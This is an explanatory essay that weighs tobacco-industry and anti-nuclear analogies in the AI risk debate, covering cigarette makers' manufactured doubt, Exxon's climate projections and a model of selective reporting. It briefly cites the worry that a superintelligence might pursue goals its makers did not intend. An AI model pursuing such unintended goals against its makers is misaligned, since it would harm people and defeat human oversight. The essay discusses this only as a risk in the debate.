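# Tobacco and Anti-Nuclear Comparisons in the AI Risk Debate

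## The two accusations and what each must prove

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare the other side to cigarette makers or to the movement against nuclear power. Critics of AI companies accuse them of hiding a danger, as cigarette makers did when they knew that smoking caused cancer but told the public for decades that the science was unsettled. Opponents of AI regulation say that people who warn about AI are exaggerating the danger, just as the anti-nuclear movement, in their view, frightened the public away from a safe and clean source of energy.

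In *We've been here before!*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) compared AI companies to the tobacco industry and argued that they are "knowingly" misleading the public to sell products. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) wrote in his newsletter that overblown fear had stifled nuclear power, leading to millions of early deaths from air pollution, and that it could stifle AI too.

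### Frontier AI and the harms people fear

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 these models run products such as ChatGPT, write text and software, and can carry out long tasks with little supervision. An AI developer is a company that trains and sells such models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A safety advocate here is someone who argues that advanced AI could cause very serious harm and that governments should regulate, slow or stop it.

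Some of the feared harms are already before the courts. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT has contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 pending lawsuits against OpenAI and likened them to those that almost every US state brought against the tobacco industry in the 1990s. Other critics worry about data centres, military uses of AI, discrimination and the loss of privacy.

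Other harms lie in the future, and the largest is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument is that a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human, might pursue goals its makers did not intend because of a mistake in its design or training, or that a malicious person might build one to do harm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. It also reports estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and of up to 20% from Elon Musk. These are personal judgements that nobody can check against a record of past cases, but many AI researchers hold similar views. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the writer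 Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

The dispute divides both the industry and its critics. Anthropic and OpenAI have pressed Washington to take the risks of the most advanced systems seriously. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies chips to both, has warned Washington against "science fiction" fears, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Many critics of the industry also think that talk of extinction is a diversion. A company can therefore face one of the accusations while siding with those who face the other.

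### Who makes the tobacco accusation

Two groups make it, and they disagree about what the industry is hiding.

Those who fear catastrophe accuse the AI industry of hiding the danger of the technology itself. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) listed conflict of interest among the reasons people dismiss AI risk. He wrote that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe and not addictive, and that oil companies rejected concerns about fossil fuels and the climate "despite knowing better." He expected no more candour from people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development.

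Yampolskiy's explanation only partly fits his examples. In his account, oil companies knew the truth and denied it, while AI researchers find the truth hard to accept because their income depends on not accepting it, which describes sincere error. He calls the sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings". He concedes that the evidence is weaker for future superintelligent systems than for existing ones, since nobody can test a system that does not exist. He therefore reserves the word "denial" for people who dismiss the risks of existing AI, and calls doubt about future AI "skepticism".

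The journalist David Sirota brought the same charge to a wider public in 2023. A conversation with Max Tegmark, a physicist who warns that AI could end human life, prompted his Jacobin article *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook*. In *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco*, published in his own newsletter, he predicted that executives and lobbyists would use papers by academics with company ties to make their case, and that policymakers might not know about the ties.

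Guest, who belongs to the group that cares about present harms, thinks the industry profits from a myth that its machines are intelligent. Tegmark's worry is nearly the opposite, that the industry plays down how dangerous intelligent machines could be. Guest adds that AI companies burn fossil fuels wastefully while pretending to want to fight climate change, and that they give academics conflicts of interest by funding researchers and institutes. Her grounds for the word "knowingly" are mainly that companies in other industries have often lied to sell products, and she sees no reason to assume that AI companies are different. That record is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what any particular AI company knows.

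Sirota and Guest both rely on *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares the tobacco industry's funding of universities with that of 14 large technology companies, including OpenAI. Abdalla and Abdalla identified 49 computer science faculty at four leading North American universities who had published on the ethics of AI. They could establish whether 33 of them had ever received a grant or award from one of the companies, and 19 (58%) had. When they also counted company money during graduate study and any past employment, the figure rose to 32 of 33.

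The share of ethics researchers with direct funding from technology companies was close to the share among all computer science faculty with known funding at the same universities, which was 52%. Such funding was common throughout the discipline. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that the companies intended to influence academia. Litigation forced the tobacco companies to release their internal documents, but no comparable lawsuit had opened the technology companies' files. Abdalla and Abdalla also call the analogy imperfect, and say they chose it anyway because they wanted the reader's gut reaction against tobacco money to carry over. Their subject was research on ethics and fairness. Sirota extended the argument to a cover-up of catastrophic risk.

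By 2026 the two groups were openly at odds. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies do something "radically different" from the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies, he says, flood the debate with possible future risks. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, and Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, make similar arguments. If they are right, the industry is still deceiving people, but by exaggerating a danger, which is what the nuclear comparison accuses campaigners of doing.

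### Who makes the anti-nuclear accusation

Guest relies on a European Environment Agency report about the harm caused by neglecting the precautionary principle. Roughly, the principle is that a lack of full scientific proof is no reason to delay protective measures when an activity might cause serious harm. The best-known version of the anti-nuclear accusation is that this same principle caused a disaster.

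Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that people invented the principle to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power, and that this was "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime." He measures the loss by an unfulfilled plan that President Nixon announced in 1973, which Andreessen describes as 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000.

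Andreessen puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for what he calls a six-decade campaign of demoralization against technology. The list also includes "sustainability", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle. He also holds that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, because AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. He calls failing to prevent them "a form of murder." The manifesto's first section, headed "Lies", begins "We are being lied to", but Andreessen names no liar and later writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. The manifesto is a list of beliefs and offers no evidence about who invented the precautionary principle or what stopped the plants. Andreessen has kept to the general position. In *Beyond P(doom)*, a June 2026 conversation (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he again named regulation among the main barriers to progress.

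*The Enemies of Progress*, published in From the New World, is blunter. It describes well-funded activists with "pseudo-religious fervor" who would destroy a young field over hypothetical doomsday scenarios, then reveals that they are the "nuclear Doomers" behind the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. That law created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the article calls a de facto ban on nuclear energy.

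Ng's letter is more careful about whom it accuses. He exempts anyone with a sincere concern about a specific effect of AI, such as human extinction. He deeply disagrees with people who hold that view but respects their intellectual honesty. He accuses organizations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI, and the lobbyists, politicians and attention-seekers who spread those messages. He cites a large study by a UK group that tested alarming messages. Warnings of extinction largely failed, warnings about AI in warfare and about the environment did better, and job loss and harm to children also moved people to act. Ng grants that each of these topics deserves serious attention but objects to one-sided use of them. His examples are claims about data centres, whose environmental effects he thinks the public greatly overrates, and layoffs that companies blame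 on AI when the real cause was overhiring during the pandemic.

Ng also accuses some AI companies, writing that big developers call AI dangerous in order to block open-source projects, which give away software that competes with theirs. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. He makes a similar charge in the letter's nuclear passage, where he says that oil companies worked for years to create the fear of nuclear energy, a historical claim that needs to be checked separately. The letter therefore contains something like a tobacco accusation, in which an industry spreads a falsehood to protect its sales, except that the alleged falsehood is that a rival product is dangerous, rather than that the industry's own product is safe.

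Ng wants rules for harmful applications of AI but no limits on AI development itself. He fears that one badly drafted state law could stifle development nationwide, so he supports a White House proposal for federal rules that would override such state laws.

Safety advocates sometimes make nuclear comparisons themselves. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reported that in October 2026 a former safety lead at OpenAI called for AI to be regulated like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy" before each release. An opponent of regulation would take that as an admission that the comparison is fair. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, discusses a different precedent, the 1980s campaign to halt the build-up of nuclear weapons. Arguments about that campaign concern arms control and have little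 bearing on whether the world lost a safe source of electricity.

### The premises

Few of these writers set out their accusation step by step. Laid out in full, the tobacco accusation has four premises:

- T1. The firm knows of the harm.
- T2. The firm denies the harm or hides it.
- T3. The firm shapes research to create doubt.
- T4. The doubt delays justified regulation.

T1 distinguishes lying from being wrong, and Yampolskiy's discussion of bias leaves open whether it holds. The two groups also interpret it differently. For Guest, the firm must know that its product is harmful now or doesn't do what the advertising promises. For Sirota and Tegmark, the firm must know that the product might one day be catastrophic, which is weaker knowledge than knowing how many people a product has killed. T2 is difficult to argue for anyone who fears catastrophe, because many people at AI companies warn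 of the danger publicly. The dispute over T2 is whether a firm can speak openly about a general danger and still conceal particular findings.

T3 describes manufactured doubt, which is uncertainty that an interested party deliberately creates or magnifies beyond what the evidence supports. A firm can produce it without faking anything, through selective reporting, in which it publishes or circulates only the true results that favour its side. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* applies this part of the comparison to AI from the safety side. T4 requires the regulation to have been "justified", so an accuser has to show that it was a good idea given what people knew at the time, which proof of bad conduct does not establish.

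The anti-nuclear accusation has five:

- N1. Nuclear power was safer than its alternatives.
- N2. Its opponents exaggerated the danger.
- N3. Their campaign stopped it.
- N4. The loss exceeded the harm averted.
- N5. AI is like nuclear power in the ways that matter.

Some of these claims can also be true while others are false. Nuclear power could have been safe, and its opponents wrong about it, while the plants went unbuilt for some other reason, such as their cost. N1 through N4 would then describe a tragedy for which no one was to blame. None of the five claims concerns motives, which fits Andreessen's argument because he blames ideas more than people. Ng's charge of propaganda also requires showing that the accused are insincere, and he makes it against only some of his opponents.

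The anti-nuclear accusation also depends more on its historical precedent than the tobacco accusation does. An investigator could test T1 to T4 directly from an AI developer's documents and conduct, and a developer that had done all four would be guilty even if no cigarette company had ever existed. The tobacco record shows what to look for and that companies do such things. The anti-nuclear accusation needs its precedent because most of what the world would lose by blocking AI lies in the future, where nobody can measure it. Andreessen and Ng therefore have to infer the size of that loss from the nuclear case, and they need premise N5 to make that inference.

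### Missed danger and false alarm

The two accusations concern opposite errors. The tobacco accusation is about missed danger, the failure to act on a real hazard, as when governments waited while smokers died. The anti-nuclear accusation is about false alarm, where people act against a hazard that is absent or small. In that case, governments acted against nuclear power, and people breathed coal smoke instead.

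With the same evidence, a regulator who tries harder to avoid missing real hazards will raise more false alarms, and vice versa. In a simple model, let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *M* the harm from missing it, and *F* the harm from a false alarm. If regulation would remove the hazard completely, regulating does less expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*M* + *F*). If missing the hazard would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, so a regulator should sometimes act on a hazard that is probably not real. If a false alarm would do nine times as much harm as missing the hazard, the threshold is 90%. Real regulation is rarely all or nothing and seldom removes a hazard completely, so the model does not determine how strict a rule should be.

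The tobacco accusation is that companies push the public's estimate of *p* below what the evidence supports. In the anti-nuclear accusation, campaigners push that estimate too high and leave *F* out of the calculation. Both accusations could be true, because they concern different people and often different hazards. For example, a government could overlook what chatbots do to suicidal users while overreacting to the prospect of extinction, or it could do the reverse.

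## How tobacco and oil companies manufactured doubt

Cigarette makers left the fullest record of any industry that set out to manufacture doubt. Lawsuits and leaks exposed millions of their internal documents, and a federal judge ruled that the companies had committed fraud. Oil companies left a thinner record, and they still dispute what it means.

### The cigarette makers' campaign

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Much stronger evidence came in 1950, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung cancer patients in London hospitals with patients who had other illnesses. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it.

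Comparing smokers with non-smokers is open to dispute, because the two groups might differ in some other way that causes cancer. In 1953 doctors at the Sloan-Kettering hospital in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. Reader's Digest, the world's most widely circulated publication at the time, had already run an article called "Cancer by the Carton". *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a media frenzy over the mouse study and panic among the cigarette companies.

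In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, whose head, John Hill, persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it. Kayser-Bril dates the industry's mantra, "More research is needed", to this meeting.

On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

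The committee hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. In 1954 it sent a pamphlet that played up favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. Weatherall and colleagues, who draw on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, divide the industry's work into "selective sharing" (promoting independent studies that happened to suit it) and "biased production" (paying for studies and publishing only the helpful ones). Some of the science the committee supported was excellent. For example, Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, which helped cigarette makers by giving people something else to blame.

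The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but the industry continued to promote doubt. The most famous sentence in its archives, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 proposal for an advertising campaign, whose writer called doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Later accounts disagree about which company wrote the proposal, but the evidence points to Brown & Williamson, the maker of Kool cigarettes. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* gives the serial numbers that place it in that company's files, next to a memo in which an executive vice president, John Burgard, ordered the project. The author was probably Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor, though that is an educated guess. Brown & Williamson later developed the advertisements and tested them on focus groups.

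In May 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the industry's Tobacco Institute, described the strategy of the previous twenty years to the institute's president. He called it a "holding strategy" that consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to a passage from the US government's racketeering case that SourceWatch reproduces. Panzer wanted to go further and give the public other explanations for smokers' illnesses. He suggested that smokers might differ from other people in their heredity and the pressures they live under, or that air pollution, viruses and food additives might be responsible. He expected millions of people to welcome the message that such alternatives were "at least as possible", according to the extracts in Landman's *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*.

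### What the internal documents proved

Anyone who followed the news in 1970 knew that cigarette makers disputed the science and had a great deal of money at stake. That was a good reason to suspect them of lying, but it didn't prove that they were. The eminent statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker and a consultant to the industry, doubted until he died that smoking caused cancer, and he seems to have been sincere.

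The proof came from the companies' own documents. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, stole confidential papers. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes how they reached Congress and Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who received them from a source calling himself "Mr. Butts". In July 1995, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* introduced a series of papers on the documents in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Lawsuits by the states then made far more documents public, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco documents.

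These papers showed what people in the companies knew. In 1953, before the Plaza meeting, R. J. Reynolds chemist Claude Teague surveyed the published research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In July 1963, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote privately that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it.

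The papers also showed why the companies kept denying addiction. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes an internal Tobacco Institute memo whose writer called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". The companies blamed smokers for freely choosing to smoke, and admitting that smokers were addicted would have undermined that argument. In 1997, Philip Morris conceded to the Senate that cigarettes were addictive "under some definitions".

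Outsiders had also been unable to see who chose the research. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used the leaked papers to examine how the industry's lawyers took part in selecting scientific projects, a job scientists normally do. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* recounts that a 1989 planning document for a major British tobacco company showed the industry knew its voluntary marketing codes didn't work. The companies promoted these apparent concessions anyway, to avoid binding rules and keep their access to governments.

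No single document proves the whole case, and the most famous, the "Doubt is our product" proposal, proves less than its reputation suggests. It is strong evidence for premise T3, that the firm set out to create doubt, but not for T1, that the firm knew of the harm. The objectives that accompanied it include ridding the public of the "false conviction" that smoking causes cancer. Taken at their word, the marketers thought that the science was wrong and that a controversy would give them a chance to explain the "real facts". The evidence for T1 comes from people like Teague and Yeaman.

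Mississippi sued the tobacco industry in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and other states followed. These lawsuits avoided the argument over individual responsibility that had defeated many smokers in court. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states. According to *Taming Tobacco*, they agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, restrict how they marketed to minors and disband the organisations that had promoted doubt.

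In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the major tobacco companies in a civil racketeering case that the US government had brought in 1999. Unlike a settlement, the ruling determined the companies' liability. In an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, Kessler found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the health effects of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine, "light" cigarettes and second-hand smoke. She wrote that they had sold their product "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success". An appeals court upheld her main findings in 2009.

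It is harder to establish how far the deception delayed regulation (T4). Weatherall and colleagues point out that smoking was part of ordinary life, including for doctors and legislators, and that the industry gave generously to politicians. Regulation might have come slowly anyway. The industry also later had reason to play down its success. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor describes cigarette makers telling courts that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame. If that were true, the companies' half-century campaign would have created no doubt. It seems much more likely that the campaign caused some of the delay, but nobody can say how many years.

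### What Exxon's scientists projected

In 2015, InsideClimate News and journalists working with the *Los Angeles Times* published internal Exxon documents about the company's climate research. Exxon scientist James Black had briefed top managers on global warming in 1977. A 1979 internal study said that, according to the most widely held theory, current trends in fossil fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050", but it also stressed the "great uncertainty" of existing climate models.

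Similarly, a 1982 primer for managers estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.3°C to 3.1°C. But it also said that there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence" of warming yet and that scientists would probably not detect any before 1995. Both statements were reasonable in 1982.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the accuracy of the company's forecasts. They reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, mostly with academic co-authors. The other four came from outside research that company scientists had relayed. Supran and colleagues converted the graphs into numbers and compared them with measured temperatures up to 2019.

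A forecast of warming can fail because the physics is wrong or because the forecaster guessed wrongly how much carbon dioxide people would emit. Supran and colleagues therefore tested each projection in two ways. They first compared the predicted warming per decade with the actual warming. They then corrected for the guess about emissions by calculating

implied response = 3.7 × Δ*T* / Δ*F*

where Δ*T* is the change in temperature and Δ*F* is the change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that human activity traps, in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the result is the warming that a doubling would bring. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observed value included zero.

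Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Several projections were high and low versions of the same forecast, so Supran and colleagues also counted each graph or table only once. By that count, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second. Their headline range of 63% to 83% spans both counts.

On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections of the period. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming the temperature would stay the same. The company's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%. The predictions that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

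Exxon's scientists agreed with outside researchers and were about as confident. This is better evidence of what the company knew than the fact that its forecast came true, because nobody in 1982 could have known that it would. The company's projections had an uncertainty of about 21%, against 16% for the academics, and neither range included zero warming. But the agreement also means that Exxon knew roughly what everybody in the field knew. Five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, and Exxon had no secret comparable to Yeaman's memo on nicotine.

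### What the company told the public

Critics of ExxonMobil (Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999) say its public statements contradicted its own science. In a 1988 memo, an Exxon public affairs manager proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in conclusions about the greenhouse effect. Between 1979 and 1985, company scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, announced in 1995 that it had been detected. Yet in 2004 ExxonMobil still said publicly that scientific uncertainties limited any objective measure of the human role, and in 2013 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent".

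Quotations like these prove little about a company's overall message, since a critic can always pick the worst ones. ExxonMobil said that journalists had done this, and challenged the public to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind". Supran and Oreskes responded in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017) with a content analysis, a method in which researchers classify every document by fixed rules and count the results. They classified 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in *The New York Times* that look like opinion articles), by whether the writers acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and caused by humans.

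| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Of those, acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. In 1997, before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on emissions, Mobil wrote in one that the science was "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". Eight other advertorials promoting doubt appeared that year.

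In 2000, ExxonMobil's advertorial "Unsettled Science" printed a real graph of past sea temperatures, reconstructed by the oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin. He called this use of his data "very misleading". The data came from the Sargasso Sea, a part of the North Atlantic, and he said they had no bearing on whether humans were warming the planet.

The 80% figure for internal documents depends on an allowance for early doubt. Supran and Oreskes excused doubt about whether the world was warming in documents dated 1990 or earlier, and doubt about the human cause in documents dated 1995 or earlier, because the IPCC reached its conclusions in those years. Nearly all the internal documents are older than 1990. Without this allowance, 61% of the internal documents that took a position both acknowledged and doubted human-caused warming, 17% only acknowledged it, and 22% only doubted it. The private papers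 therefore mixed acceptance and doubt, while the advertisements contained only the doubt. This was still misleading, but the company did not simply accept the science in private and deny it in public.

The dates create a similar difficulty. The internal documents run from 1977 to 1995 and the advertorials from 1989 to 2004, so much of the comparison is of private statements from one decade with public statements from the next. Scientific opinion grew firmer over that time, which makes the later doubt look worse. Supran and Oreskes found the same trend when they compared only documents from overlapping years. The peer-reviewed papers also help because they cover the whole period, and those the company's scientists published in the late 1990s and early 2000s contradicted its advertisements from the same years.

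Supran and Oreskes accept ExxonMobil's claim that its researchers followed the developing science and published their findings, and they do not accuse the company of hiding its research. ExxonMobil did a good deal to deny the harm but little to conceal it.

### ExxonMobil's reply and the courts

ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development, Vijay Swarup, replied to the study in the same journal in 2020. He objected that it covered less than 3% of the company's advertorials in *The New York Times* and did not clearly distinguish Exxon from Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. He also cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in content analysis.

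The complaint about numbers is weak. Supran and Oreskes (2020) explain in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that most advertorials had nothing to do with climate, and that at most 4% took a position on it. They had since examined 1,448 advertisements and found the same pattern.

Swarup's better point was that the best-known memos came from Exxon, while the advertorials from before the merger were Mobil's, and Exxon's memos can't show that Mobil lied. Supran and Oreskes responded with a 1983 Mobil status report. The report noted "considerable scientific uncertainty" but also relayed estimates that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the world by 3 to 6°F, and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Mobil therefore knew of the danger more than a decade before its 1997 advertisements, even if in less detail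 than Exxon did.

Both sides have interests to declare. ExxonMobil had paid Neuendorf to write her review for use in litigation, and Swarup did not disclose this. Supran and Oreskes disclosed that the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for their 2017 study, and that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported fossil fuel divestment campaigns. One of them classified all 187 documents, and both classified a random sample of 36 as a check, agreeing on the overall position in 89% of cases. They were not neutral, but their rules are public and anyone can apply them to the same documents.

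No court has found that oil companies defrauded the public, as Kessler found tobacco companies had. ExxonMobil won the most relevant trial so far. In December 2019 a New York judge, Barry Ostrager, ruled that the state's attorney general had failed to prove that the company misled investors about how it accounted for the costs of climate regulation. He added that the case concerned securities fraud and that his ruling did not absolve ExxonMobil of responsibility for climate change.

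Cities and states have since pressed other claims. Boulder, Colorado, is suing ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy over the local costs of climate change, and Colorado's highest court voted 5–2 to let the case continue, Courthouse News reported. The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court with the Trump administration's support. The justices heard the case on 5 October 2026 and "appeared divided", according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026). They had not ruled as of early December.

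The Supreme Court's decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar lawsuits go ahead, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). It will probably not settle whether the oil companies deceived anyone. The companies argue that emissions are a national matter for federal courts, where judges have thrown out similar suits. If they win on that ground, a jury may never hear the evidence of deception in those cases.

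### How true results can mislead

The Sargasso Sea graph and Hueper's asbestos research were both genuine science. Weatherall and colleagues built a mathematical model to test how much a propagandist could mislead people using only genuine science.

In the model, scientists have to choose between two options. They know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is slightly better, but the scientists do not know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. Those who lean towards B test it a set number of times and share the results with their neighbours in the network. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The process repeats until the scientists agree.

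Policymakers in the model start out sceptical of B and do no experiments themselves. They listen to some of the scientists and update their beliefs by the same rule the scientists use. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every result and forwards only those in which B happened to do badly. The propagandist invents nothing and has no influence on the scientists.

Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time. A scientist who tries it ten times will see four or fewer successes about 17% of the time, by chance. If 100 scientists each run one such study, about 17 will get results that make B look worse than A.

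Now take a policymaker who starts at even odds and is trying to decide whether B's success rate is 60% or 40%. Under Bayes' rule, a study with *x* successes in *n* trials multiplies the odds in favour of B by

(0.6 / 0.4)^(2*x* − *n*) = 1.5^(2*x* − *n*)

A typical study, with six successes in ten, multiplies the odds by 1.5², or 2.25. A study with four successes divides them by 2.25. Suppose the policymaker hears directly from five scientists with typical results and receives the 17 misleading studies from the propagandist. Even if each of those 17 had as many as four successes, the five typical studies would cancel only five of them. The remaining 12 would each divide the odds by 2.25, and the policymaker would put the chance that B is better at about 1 in 17,000. Reading all 100 studies once each would typically have put the odds in favour of B above 10³⁵ to 1.

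Larger studies make this trick much harder. If each scientist tries B 100 times, a study will show fewer than 50 successes only about 2% of the time, so 100 scientists will produce about two misleading studies instead of 17. Those two will usually show 48 or 49 successes, and each will divide the odds by roughly two to five, while one typical study with 60 successes multiplies them by more than 3,000. Larger studies help even when the total amount of data is fixed. If the scientists can run only 1,000 trials in total, ten studies of 100 trials will most likely produce no misleading studies for the propagandist to forward, while 100 studies of ten trials will produce about 17.

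Weatherall and colleagues ran the full model many times with different settings. Over a wide range of them, the scientists settled on the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the falsehood. They describe the process as a tug of war. On average, a policymaker's belief in B after each round is

*B*(*t* + 1) = *Y*ₚ × *Y*ₛ × *B*(*t*)

where *Y*ₛ, the pull of the scientists, is always greater than 1 and *Y*ₚ, the pull of the propagandist, is always less than 1. If their product is below 1, the propagandist is winning, and a longer scientific debate makes the policymaker's beliefs worse. Adding more scientists can also make things worse if the policymaker listens to the same few as before, because the newcomers produce more stray results for the propagandist to collect.

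The propagandist can also pay for its own studies and publish only those that support its position. If it can afford 1,000 trials of an option that works 60% of the time, it could run 1,000 single-trial studies and publish only the failures, about 400 of them. This works, but Weatherall and colleagues found that forwarding other people's results is often more effective, and it is cheaper and harder to detect. Outright fraud is riskier than either and often unnecessary.

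The policymakers are only partly rational, because they apply Bayes' rule correctly to each result but don't consider why it reached them. A more careful policymaker would reason that a lobbyist forwards only bad news about B, and that 17 bad results out of 100 is roughly what a 60% success rate should produce. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might adjust for biased sources, though this is difficult when they don't know how many studies the lobbyist left out, or even that the sender is a lobbyist. The model also counts a result twice if the policymaker hears it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the general pattern remained. The model cannot prove that this happened with cigarettes, but it makes the historians' explanation more credible by showing that the method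 could have worked without any false statements.

### The same mechanism can produce a false alarm

Weatherall and colleagues wrote about industry, but the same arithmetic applies when the propagandist is not a company, or when the product under attack is the safer one. Suppose that a new medicine causes a side effect in 40% of patients and the old one causes it in 50%. About 17% of ten-patient studies of the new medicine will find the side effect in six or more patients. A campaigner who forwards only those studies could convince a regulator that the new medicine is more dangerous than the old one. The regulator would then ban it, and more people would suffer the side effect. Anti-nuclear campaigners, or oil companies that wanted people to fear a competitor, could have misled the public in this way without inventing any evidence.

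Policymakers can also be misled by people without bad intentions. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a "fair" journalist who always reports one result from each side. American broadcasters worked under roughly this kind of rule, the Fairness Doctrine, from 1949 to 1987, and the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime. In the model, policymakers who relied on the fair journalist still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than those who saw all the evidence. In another version, the journalist reported only surprising results, and policymakers sometimes ended up believing the wrong theory. Weatherall and colleagues considered that version inconclusive because the outcome depended heavily on the size of the studies. It is still suggestive, because an alarming result about a technology that most studies find safe is the kind of surprise that makes news.

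A true statistic, whether alarming or reassuring, therefore does not show that the person or company quoting it is honest. An investigator can detect selective reporting only by comparing what someone reported with everything they could have reported. Supran and Oreskes could do this for ExxonMobil because the company had published a long list of its own research.

### What made the cases damning

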